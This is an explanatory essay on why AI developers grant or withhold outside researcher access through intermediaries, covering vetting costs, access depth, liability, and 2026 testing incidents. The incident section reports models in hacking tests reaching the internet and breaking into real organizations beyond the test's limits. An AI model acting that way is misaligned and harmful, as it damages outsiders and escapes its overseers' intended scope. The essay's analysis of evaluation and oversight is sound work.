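# Why AI developers use or avoid intermediaries for researcher access

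## What an access intermediary does and what a developer weighs

Researcher access gives people outside an AI company the permission and technical means to study its model beyond what ordinary customers get. A frontier developer, a company that trains and controls one of the most capable AI models, can arrange this access itself or use an access intermediary. An intermediary is a third party, such as a university, a nonprofit evaluator or an industry body, that does some of the work of providing access. It may select the researchers, host the model, supervise its use, run tests or publish results. The developer's choice depends on money, legal exposure, secrecy and control over what the public learns about the product.

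### Why outsiders need the developer's consent

Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the company keeps control of the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Everyone else sends prompts and receives answers through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software query the model automatically. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attribute this restriction to commercial concerns and worry about misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it without asking, but the company behind a closed model can refuse access, set conditions or shut the account, whether the researcher is an academic or a government body. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic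 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

A legal mandate to grant access or accept outside review would take that choice away. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly does this for the companies that sign it, by calling for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

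An ordinary customer account does support some research. Bucknall and Trager surveyed published papers and interviewed AI researchers, and found that most studies of what a model can do needed only the ability to query it many times over. Other work suffered more. Researchers dropped projects on behavior that only the most capable systems show, and they often could not explain their results because they did not know how the company had trained the model. Bucknall and Trager recommended a special research API with five additions:

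- the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word);
- fine-tuning, which is further training on the researcher's own data;
- stable versions that remain available after a newer system ships;
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size;
- information about the model's size and training data.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. It needs more access than any of these because the researcher has to read and alter those workings directly.

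The survey is three years old, and the companies' products have changed since. But customers still face the released product's safeguards, which can hide what the underlying model can do, and rate limits that may prevent them from collecting a large enough sample, as Charnock and colleagues note. Safety researchers also have to send prompts that look like abuse, and a company may suspend them for it.

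### Six functions that can stay or move

Providing researcher access involves several jobs, and a developer can keep some and hand over others. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides the decision about access into which parts of a model to open, what people may do with them, and which groups may do it. Carrying out that decision involves six functions.

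| Function | If the developer keeps it | If a third party takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting researchers | Company staff read the applications and do the vetting | A university or public body decides who qualifies |
| Contracting | Each researcher signs the company's terms | Researchers sign with the intermediary, which has one agreement with the company |
| Hosting | The model runs behind the company's own interface or on its premises | A public research facility runs the interface |
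| Supervising use | Company staff watch the logs and stop misuse | The intermediary watches and reports breaches |
| Reviewing publications | The company reads drafts and removes confidential material | An independent reviewer settles what has to come out |
| Answering for misuse | The company bears the loss and the blame | The intermediary accepts a share by contract |

Vetting here means checking who a researcher is, what they intend to do and whether they can do it safely. A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove confidential information from a report before publication.

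A developer may formally hand a function to an intermediary but keep the power that goes with it. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that independent scrutiny requires the developer to give up some control over who does the work and who pays them, what they examine and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. They add that whoever grants access has a de facto veto over everything else. For example, a university might approve a hundred researchers, but the developer could still decline to activate their accounts unless it had promised in advance to honor the university's decision.

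Developers have the most reason to keep hosting in-house, and they can do so while delegating the other functions. An API can give outsiders some tools for fairly deep access to a model while its weights stay on the company's servers.

Four arrangements show how differently the functions can be divided. In an in-house access program, the developer selects the researchers and sets their terms. In OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, researchers apply to the company, and those it accepts receive credit to spend on its API.

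In delegated vetting, an intermediary selects the researchers while the model stays with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that universities, government or civil society organizations authorize researchers. One candidate is the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing power and other tools. The aim is to admit more people and make it harder for a company to favor researchers friendly to it.

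An external evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or safety practices. Unlike other intermediaries, it does the research with its own staff instead of giving other people access to the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to assess autonomy on long tasks, deception, offensive cybersecurity and other areas.

An embedded assessor is an external evaluator whose staff work inside the developer's premises or systems for a period. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk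 assessment teams. Anthropic chose METR and hosts the work, while METR does the testing and publishes its findings, subject to Anthropic's narrow right to redact. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Safety researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much narrower than OpenAI had promised.

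### Research, audits and two kinds of safe harbor

An audit measures a system or a company against an existing standard. Research starts from a question that may have no agreed method or expected answer. Anderljung and colleagues count both as external scrutiny, along with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They suggest that scrutinizers of frontier models resemble scientists more than auditors, because tests may not yet exist for the worst capabilities and because a company can prepare for a fixed test. Volkswagen, for example, designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests.

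A developer knows an auditor's checklist in advance, but it cannot predict what researchers will find when they are free to choose what to investigate. The 2026 arrangements combine auditing and research, with more emphasis on research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi complained that none of OpenAI's four assessments would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the part closest to an audit.

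The phrase "safe harbor" also has two meanings in this field. A researcher safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account suspension. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* calls protection from lawsuits the legal safe harbor and protection from suspension the technical one, which includes a right to appeal. A developer safe harbor is a law that reduces liability for developers that meet stated conditions, such as independent verification. A company could offer a researcher safe harbor by changing its terms of service, but a developer safe harbor requires legislation.

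### How deep access goes

Access depth is how much of a model a researcher can reach. With black-box access, the researcher sees only outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text the model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities or a limited view of activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a prompt). It usually also includes fine-tuning. White-box access gives the researcher all the internals, including gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on a task.

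The depth of a tester's access affects what a test can detect. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester who samples it 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing that answer. A tester with access to token probabilities can directly calculate how likely the model is to give the answer in a particular wording.

Charnock and colleagues combine depth with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time, to form three access levels.

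Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model before release, including versions without safety training, see its reasoning text, and turn the safety filters on and off. The developer supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), a general description of the topics in the training data, and a list of safeguards. The evaluator has at least 20 business days.

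AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds fine-tuning without content filters, control over how the model picks its tokens, token probabilities, the safety filters' responses, and a detailed description of the company's own tests. The minimum time is the same.

AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It adds full activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them.

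Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to three standards in the EU Code, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. In practice, evaluators have had less time than even the lowest level calls for. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They also wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, but that may already be out of date. Staff from Goodfire, an interpretability company, are to work at OpenAI and analyze models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though, so it falls somewhere between outside scrutiny and contracting.

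### The developer's sum

A developer has three options for any given study: no access, an in-house program or an intermediary. The value of each to the company can be set out as a sum:

Net value = T + C − V − M − S − F

T is research value and public trust. C is regulatory credit, meaning any favorable legal treatment a developer earns by granting access or accepting outside review. V is the cost of vetting. M is the expected loss from misuse, S is the expected loss of secrets, and F is the harm to the developer from findings it does not control. These terms are a way to organize the considerations, not a published model, and nobody has measured them in a common unit.

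The expected loss from misuse is its probability times the damage it would cause. In a hypothetical case, a one-in-10,000 chance that a researcher's misuse costs the company $1 billion is an expected loss of $100,000, which could easily exceed everything the company spends on that researcher.

| Term | No access | In-house program | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research value and trust (T) | Little; the public has the company's word and tests of the released product | Useful research, but the company picked its own examiners | Similar research, and more trust if the third party is independent |
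| Regulatory credit (C) | None | Only where the law accepts company-run access | Larger where the law rewards independent review |
| Vetting cost (V) | None | The developer pays all of it | Shared or moved, with fees and negotiation added |
| Misuse (M) | Lowest | Depends on the developer's own safeguards | Depends on the intermediary's care and on who answers for a failure |
| Secrets (S) | Lowest | Limited to the people the company admits | One more organization holds sensitive material |
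| Uncontrolled findings (F) | Low, but customers still publish | Low if the company reviews drafts | Highest if the third party publishes without approval |

Refusing access appears to have little downside on four of the six considerations, but a company that keeps all outside researchers out before release may not learn of a dangerous capability its own staff overlooked, and may then make a worse decision about whether to release.

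Only the differences between the other two options matter, so research value doesn't affect the choice if the same researchers would run the same experiments either way. Using an intermediary is better when the extra trust, the extra credit and the saving on vetting outweigh the extra exposure to misuse, leaks and unwelcome findings. Some of that exposure is specific to intermediaries. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. People familiar with the 2026 negotiations told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that AI companies feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals.

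The answer can also change with the depth of access. At AL1 there is little to steal, so a developer might hand over selecting researchers mainly to save its staff's time. At AL3 the model's internals are exposed, and a small difference in how well the intermediary protects them could outweigh any saving on vetting. Charnock and colleagues think these risks can probably be contained through interfaces that keep the weights in place, non-disclosure agreements and on-site work, and they consider AL2 within reach for developers today. That seems reasonable for AL2, but there is very little experience with AL3 to judge from.

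A developer cannot gain much public trust from an outside evaluation without giving up some control over its findings. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows evaluators the material and lets them report reasoned conclusions. The public has grounds to believe a favorable report only if the evaluator was free to write an unfavorable one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The review embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, but it gave readers a reason to take METR's more favorable judgments seriously.

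A developer weighing its own costs and benefits leaves out the benefits to others. If one company pays for a shared vetting scheme, its competitors can use the resulting list of trusted researchers and gain some of the public confidence the scheme creates. Benefiting from a shared scheme without bearing its cost is called free riding. Because of it, each developer may decline to fund an intermediary that would be worth the money to the industry as a whole.

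## Sharing the cost of vetting researchers

Much of the work of vetting is the same whichever company's model a researcher wants to study. If a biologist applies to four developers, staff at all four have to check the same employer, the same publication record and often the same research plan. A shared body could check them once. How much money this would save depends on how many applicants the developers have in common and whether each developer is willing to rely on someone else's check.

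### The vetting procedure

Vetting has seven steps: application, identity and affiliation check, review of the research plan, security check, contract, monitoring, and renewal or appeal. A third party can do the early paperwork and most of the contract once for several developers. The developer's knowledge matters most in reviewing the plan and monitoring the researcher. Meta and the University of Michigan, which give researchers access to social media data, publish instructions that show what most of the steps involve.

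In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and his colleagues sketch an application form for AI researchers. Applicants would give their name, API key, proof of their affiliations, the other investigators, their research focus, a timeline, and any sensitive topics that would break the company's usage policy. Every developer needs most of these details, and only the list of sensitive topics has to vary, since each company has its own policy.

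Meta checks applicants' identity and affiliation by sending a code to their work email address and asking for a link to their page on the institution's website. It does not accept personal websites or social media profiles. These checks require no knowledge of a model, so any developer can use the results. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan, has built a reusable credential called the Researcher Passport. It had issued about 45,000 by April 2024, according to ICPSR's *April 11-12, 2024 Council Meeting Minutes* (2024). But the passport had replaced ICPSR's ordinary user accounts, so many of the 45,000 may be little more than logins. ICPSR was still planning to use the passport to authorize access to restricted data and to resources outside the archive.

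Reviewing the research plan is harder to delegate. A third party can judge whether the question is worthwhile, whether the method could answer it, and whether the researcher has thought about ethics. SOMAR, the Social Media Archive within ICPSR, asks applicants for a 250-word summary, a justification for needing the data, and an account of the ethical guidelines they will follow. For an AI model, someone also has to judge whether the experiment is safe. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusal to answer questions about pathogens. An outside biologist can assess the experiment, but only the developer knows how much the model could help an attacker once the refusals are gone, and the developer may not want to share that with the reviewer.

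Security checks on researchers range from very quick to very slow. To use SOMAR's secure computing environment, a researcher watches a seven-minute video, passes a quiz and gives examples of responsible work with sensitive data. The University of Michigan also hosts a secure lab for federal data, where everyone needs a government clearance that typically takes three months. A third party could do background checks for several developers if the developers agreed on what the checks should cover. Each developer would still have to decide which kinds of access require a thorough check.

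A shared contract may save researchers the most time. For SOMAR's most sensitive data, the lead researcher and an official of their institution both sign a data use agreement with the University of Michigan. If the institution wants different terms, negotiation usually takes up to six weeks and sometimes three months. A university seeking access from four AI developers could have to negotiate four times, whereas a single master agreement would need one negotiation and the consent of each developer's lawyers.

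The developer still does most of the monitoring because it has the logs. Under the procedure Longpre and his colleagues sketch, the developer compares a flagged account with the researcher's registration. It checks whether a recognized institution employs the researcher, whether the violations fit the declared topics and dates, and whether the researcher has published vulnerabilities without the required advance notice. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and contact the institution.

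An intermediary can do more of the monitoring if it also hosts the work. SOMAR checks everything researchers want to take out of its secure environment for information that could identify someone. This works for personal data, which can stay inside, but it would work less well for an AI model, because researchers would read any dangerous answers before anyone reviewed them.

Meta grants researchers access for two years and plans to let them extend it for two more by confirming their details. For appeals, Longpre and his colleagues want standard criteria, a deadline of perhaps 30 days and, ideally, an independent reviewer. A company that heard appeals alone would be judging its own decisions. A third party could hear appeals for every developer, provided each shared the relevant logs.

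### The researcher API proposal

The delegated vetting that *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes goes further than shared checks. It would work as follows:

1. The developer gives each partner organization its own API key, a code that identifies whose account a request comes from.
2. The partner authorizes researchers in its own network, without asking the developer about each one.
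3. The developer traces suspicious use to the partner's key.
4. The partner answers for any misuse tied to that key.

Longpre and his colleagues call this a "researcher API". They want the National AI Research Resource to help choose the partners, starting with international academic organizations and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons.

Using partner organizations appeals to a developer because it could vet 20 organizations instead of 400 people. The partners would vet the individual researchers, and Longpre and his colleagues expect them to accept this work in exchange for wider participation in AI testing. That is plausible for universities, which already know their own staff and have ethics boards. But a university held responsible for misuse may authorize only its most established researchers, and the proposal does not cover how a partner would pay for a serious accident.

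The proposal also describes the key in too little detail. If everyone at a university shares one key, the developer can trace misuse to the university but not to a person, and can stop it only by cutting off everyone. The partner could solve this by issuing each researcher a separate sub-key. The developer could then suspend one researcher without having vetted any of them.

Researchers without an institution would gain little. Longpre and his colleagues describe an artist who investigated whether the system made by Midjourney, an image-generation company, plagiarized images. Midjourney then repeatedly suspended the artist's account. No university would have been responsible for authorizing that work. Longpre and his colleagues also warn that companies may accept very few partners or leave out their critics.

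*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes a more cautious design, a review board that Percy Liang and colleagues had proposed. Researchers would tell the board their goals, the type of access they need and how they will handle ethical problems. The board would recommend proposals, and the developer would approve, reject or defer each one. The developer would not have to sort through weak applications, but it would still have to decide on those the board recommended. Harrington and Vermeulen do not think developers should have the final say.

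Companies can also save money by reviewing fewer people. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) accepts that companies may need to review researchers in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension. If a company suspended 20 of 400 registered researchers and each review cost $900, reviewing only the suspended researchers would cost $18,000, compared with $360,000 for reviewing all of them. But a malicious user would already have had access by then, so review after suspension makes more sense for ordinary prompting than for access to a model without safeguards.

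### How Michigan vetted researchers for Meta

Longpre and his colleagues cite the University of Michigan as a precedent for delegated access. The Meta Content Library lets researchers search public posts and other material from Facebook and Instagram through a website or an API. A small group began testing it in August 2023. When Meta opened it more widely, ICPSR, a data archive at the university, announced that it would independently vet every application. ICPSR provided access to the API, and Meta to the website. The arrangement covered applicants from every country. According to Meta's *Get access* page, researchers had to reapply if they substantively changed their topic, proposal or ethics documents.

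Michigan no longer does this vetting. In its winter newsletter, SOMAR (2026) reported that applications had moved to Meta's own portal on December 8, 2025, but gave no reason. The independent reviewer is now the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French organization. According to Meta, CASD's review typically takes two to three weeks, and Meta can then take another two to three weeks to process the application. CASD may ask for missing information twice, and if the application is still incomplete, it fails.

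Michigan continues to vet applicants for other data, including data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The lead researcher needs a terminal degree, such as a PhD or a law degree, and a post at a university or a nonprofit research organization. Everyone else who handles the data, including students and computing staff, has to apply separately.

It is hard to tell how well the Michigan arrangement worked, because neither Meta's application guide nor SOMAR's includes the number of applications or the approval rate. Meta (2025) mentioned feedback from "hundreds of independent researchers", which suggests the scale but is not a count of applicants. According to a library guide from The Chicago School, a university, ICPSR can take up to four weeks to review an application for restricted data, or longer if it contains mistakes. That estimate covers ICPSR's restricted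 data in general, so waiting times for Content Library applicants may have been different.

The change of reviewer shows that outside vetting can continue after a company replaces the organization that does it. It also shows how little security the intermediary has, since Meta could move the applications elsewhere even after Michigan had built a process. On December 19, 2025, Meta also paused applications for its Ad Targeting dataset, which ICPSR had been vetting. An AI intermediary that hired specialist reviewers would need some assurance that developers would keep sending it work.

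Michigan still hosts the Content Library's API for researchers who prefer its secure environment, but since March 2026 SOMAR has charged new users $1,000 for setup and $371 per month of use, or $5,452 for a full first year. Computing in Meta's own environment is free, according to SOMAR's *FAQ*. Researchers therefore pay more for independent hosting, though it may save Meta money.

### An illustrative budget

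The following figures are hypothetical. Four developers each spend a fixed $300,000 a year on a vetting office, plus $900 on each of 400 applications. Many researchers apply to more than one developer, so the 1,600 applications come from only 640 researchers. A shared body needs a larger office, at $400,000 a year, but reviews each researcher only once, for the same $900.

| | Four separate programs | One shared body |
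|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |
| Reviews | 1,600 | 640 |
| Cost of reviews | $1,440,000 | $576,000 |
| Total | $2,640,000 | $976,000 |
| Cost per developer | $660,000 | $244,000 |

Each developer saves $416,000 a year if they split the bill equally. Running one office instead of four saves $200,000 of this, and avoiding 960 repeated reviews saves the other $216,000. But each developer also has to oversee the shared body, and if that costs it more than $416,000 a year, running its own program would be cheaper.

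The example assumes a generous amount of overlap, with the average researcher applying to 2.5 developers. If all 1,600 applications came from different people, each developer's saving would fall to $200,000.

Sixteen US federal statistical agencies share one application form and website for researchers who want confidential data. The *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from NCSES, the science statistics agency that manages the project, counts 1,191 applications since December 2022. Only 17 went to two or more agencies that own data. That number leaves out researchers who applied to different agencies separately, and AI researchers have more reason to study several rival products. Still, developers should probably check how many applicants they have in common before they build a shared system.

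A more basic problem is that a developer may be spending less than $660,000 now. Longpre and his colleagues heard from researchers who never received an answer to their applications, and they suggest that backlogs arose because companies assigned few resources to reviewing applications. A developer that spends $150,000 on a slow, understaffed program would pay $94,000 more as an equal partner in the shared body, so it would have to want the much better vetting it would get.

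### What raises the cost of oversight

Duplicate checks can use up most of the saving. If a developer repeats the full $900 review for all 400 of its applicants, it spends $360,000 and keeps only $56,000 of the $416,000 saving. It could instead repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the reviews for $36,000, which should be enough to show whether the shared body is routinely careless. But this sample could easily miss a single malicious applicant, and one may be enough to cause serious harm.

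A developer might also delegate only part of the review. Suppose that $600 of the $900 goes toward assessing the research plan, and every developer does that part itself. The shared body would then cost $592,000, or $148,000 per developer. Each developer would spend another $240,000 on research plans and save $272,000 overall. If it also had to keep half of its old office for this work, the saving would drop to $122,000. Sharing would still be worthwhile, but a few extra meetings with lawyers and security staff could use up much of that saving.

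The federal system also shares only part of the process. Researchers fill in a common form, but each agency decides on access to its own data. In 2025 the average review took 53 days for an application to one agency and 129 days for an application to several, according to NCSES. Coordination may not explain the whole difference, because projects that combine data from several agencies may also be more complicated. The common form did not prevent four agencies from pausing reviews, postponing application periods or withdrawing data from the catalog that year.

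Delays like these could make shared vetting useless for tests before a model's release. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less time than a 53-day review would take. To avoid this problem, the shared body would have to clear researchers in advance and renew their clearance regularly, even for people who might never use it.

Developers may also disagree about which risks are acceptable. One company might admit doctoral students to a study of cyberattacks, while another accepts only experienced researchers who have passed a background check. If the shared body applies the stricter rule to everyone, the first company loses researchers it would have accepted. If it applies the looser rule, the second company has to check researchers again. The body could offer several levels of clearance and let each developer choose. SOMAR does something similar within one archive. Lead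 researchers need a terminal degree to use data in its secure environment, but not to download some datasets. More levels make the body more expensive to run and reduce the number of reviews that all four developers can use.

Some access is too sensitive for a developer to let anyone else decide who gets it. Before it lets someone read a model's internal workings or test an unreleased system, its security staff will want to know exactly who that person is. A third party could still help by accrediting researchers for deeper access, as Harrington and Vermeulen suggest. They also think on-site audits may require certified auditors under strict confidentiality agreements. But a developer would probably treat accreditation as the minimum and add its own checks.

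Sharing also saves little money on access this deep, because so few people receive it. Reviewing METR's six-person team at Anthropic for $900 each would cost $5,400. Checks ten times as expensive would cost $54,000, still far less than a developer's share of the office in the example. Shared vetting is more useful for access such as fine-tuning or protection from account suspension, which is risky enough to require a check and could attract hundreds of applicants.

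## Whether an intermediary shields a developer from liability and blame

An intermediary that selects researchers or tests models will sometimes make a mistake that hurts someone else. A developer would like the intermediary to pay for that mistake and take the blame. How much protection it gets depends on which of three things goes wrong:

- misuse, in which a researcher deliberately uses access to do harm;
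- an accident, in which an honest test harms outsiders, for example because a model attacks a real website;
- a damaging finding, which harms nobody directly but can later become evidence that the developer knew of a danger.

### Responsibility for someone else's mistake

To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their loss. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, but a company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, because the contractor decides how to do the job. A developer therefore gains some protection from liability by moving a test from its own staff to an outside firm.

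A developer can still be liable when a contractor it hired to test its models causes harm. The developer must take reasonable care in choosing the contractor, so it could be liable for hiring a tester without asking how the tester keeps models off the internet. It must also take care with any part of the work it still controls. If the work is likely to hurt people without special precautions, the developer can be liable when the contractor fails to take them. Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off may well count as such work, although courts have had little chance to decide.

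Under agency law, a company is generally responsible for what an agent does on its behalf and under its control. Courts also usually treat the company as knowing what the agent learned on the job. An outside evaluator that designs its own tests probably isn't the developer's agent, but a court may decide that it is if the developer writes the test plan, watches the work and edits the report. Developers have other reasons to keep control of hosting and publication, but the more control they keep, the weaker their defense that the evaluator acted independently.

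Suppose a university approves a researcher who then fine-tunes a model to write ransomware. The researcher has committed a crime, and the victims could argue that the university vetted the researcher carelessly. The university's approval would help the developer show that it had taken reasonable care. But the developer supplied the model and had the logs, so the victims could also argue that it should have noticed the ransomware and closed the account.

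Each outside organization also adds another way for unauthorized users to gain access. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorized users had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through a vendor's systems. Jungco covered the investigation under a headline that named Anthropic but not the vendor, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

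The contractor rule protects a developer more when testing causes an accident, because the tester often builds and runs the test environment, although the developer still decides whether to supply a version of the model without safeguards. The rule does very little when testing produces damaging findings, because a court will ask what the developer learned and what it did next, whoever ran the test.

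### What an indemnity is worth

A contract can shift more of the cost to the intermediary through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain events. The promise binds only the parties to the contract, so someone whose computers were damaged by a model can still sue the developer. The developer then has to collect from the intermediary, which may not have the money.

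In a hypothetical case, a research program has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $200 million loss, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. The intermediary promises to cover the whole loss but could pay only $10 million before going bankrupt. It therefore takes on $50,000 of the expected annual loss (0.5 percent of $10 million), and the developer keeps the other $950,000. If the accident happens, the developer pays $190 million instead of $200 million.

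The intermediary's competence matters more than its promise to indemnify the developer. If a specialist tester lowered the chance of the accident from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, the total expected loss would fall by $200,000, four times the value of the indemnity. If a careless tester raised the chance to just 0.53 percent, the developer would be slightly worse off, even with the indemnity, than if it had run the program alone.

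Insurance could increase how much the intermediary can pay. With a $40 million policy on top of its own $10 million, it would take on $250,000 of the expected loss, though it would probably pass the premium on to the developer in its fees. But insurers may not want to sell that policy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about exclusions for AI risks. They also want governments to require explicit coverage from frontier developers that sell to governments.

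Some losses may be too large for anyone to insure. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups suing five AI developers cite Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to underwrite.

Few testers could pay a large claim themselves. Irregular, a startup that tests AI models' hacking abilities for several developers, raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Even if it still had all that cash, it could not cover the $200 million loss in the example. Universities and governments may have more money, but state law prevents many public universities from signing an open-ended indemnity,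 and US federal agencies generally can't sign one either.

Researchers would prefer that developers indemnify them, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asks developers to do so for public interest safety research. If a developer instead demanded unlimited indemnities from its evaluators, careful organizations might refuse to sign, and those willing to sign might have little to lose.

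### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of an academic's access going wrong is Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook through his own company, Global Science Research. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan's app may have accessed the data of as many as 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data from the app to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

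Facebook learned from a newspaper in December 2015 that Kogan had passed data from his app to Cambridge Analytica. It removed the app and asked both to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the affected users. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica still had some of the data. Facebook's shares fell about 7 percent on the next trading day, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to testify before Congress.

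In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC accused the company of breaking a 2012 privacy order by misleading users about who could get their data and doing too little about apps that broke Facebook's rules. The settlement also covered facial recognition and the use of phone numbers for advertising, so the $5 billion can't all be attributed to one researcher's misconduct.

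Facebook also agreed to pay $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. For more than two years after it learned of the transfer, Facebook had told investors only that someone might misuse its users' data.

Kogan settled with the FTC without paying a fine, agreeing to delete the data and not to make false claims about how he collects personal information. Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt. Even a signed indemnity from both would have been almost worthless to Facebook.

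A company could conclude from the Kogan case that it should keep academics out, or that it should have someone vet them properly. Kogan got access under Facebook's general rules for apps, and no university checked the project on Facebook's behalf. A Facebook executive later told the British Parliament that the company had not read all of the app's terms. An independent reviewer might well have asked why a political consulting firm was involved.

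Still, better vetting would have protected Facebook mainly by preventing the misuse. After the misuse, the FTC pursued Facebook over promises it had made to its users. An AI developer that promises the public it tests dangerous models safely could similarly be pursued over that promise, whoever runs the tests.

### Outside tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026 several AI developers had to explain accidents in tests that other organizations had run. The disclosures began on July 21, when OpenAI announced that during one of its own tests, its models had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic then checked the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found three in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organizations. All three involved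 Irregular's test environment.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a simulated network to find hidden information. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24 and told Irregular on July 27. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest cases dated from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months until Anthropic found it by reading its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews. A developer that had also delegated the monitoring might have taken longer to find the problem.

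Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident on July 29. The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site. OpenAI (2026) attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration in the testing environment, thanked Irregular and said the two companies would keep working together.

OpenAI also described a separate problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately turned on internet access to make a test more realistic. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another company's. AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and found no resulting real-world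 harm, according to ComplexDiscovery.

After the tests run by Irregular and AISI, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. This suggests that OpenAI considered itself partly responsible for the conditions of those tests, even though it had not run them.

Meta was blunter in attributing its own incident to Irregular. It confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) after another news outlet had reported it. A Meta spokesperson said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let the model onto the internet. Anthropic had first described a misunderstanding, which implies that two parties were involved. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) referred to a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment.

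Irregular received some of the blame. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt described keeping models off the internet as "basic control measures". Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and that it had no open issues. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

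But the developers remained the main targets. The advocacy groups' lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants and leaves out Irregular. The developers' models had done the hacking, and the developers had deliberately switched off safeguards for the tests. They are also much richer and better known than Irregular.

Sharing a tester may also have helped the developers. Three of them disclosed accidents in the same company's test environment within about a week, so each could present its own as part of a wider problem. That would have been harder for a single developer whose in-house test had failed.

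### When a finding becomes evidence

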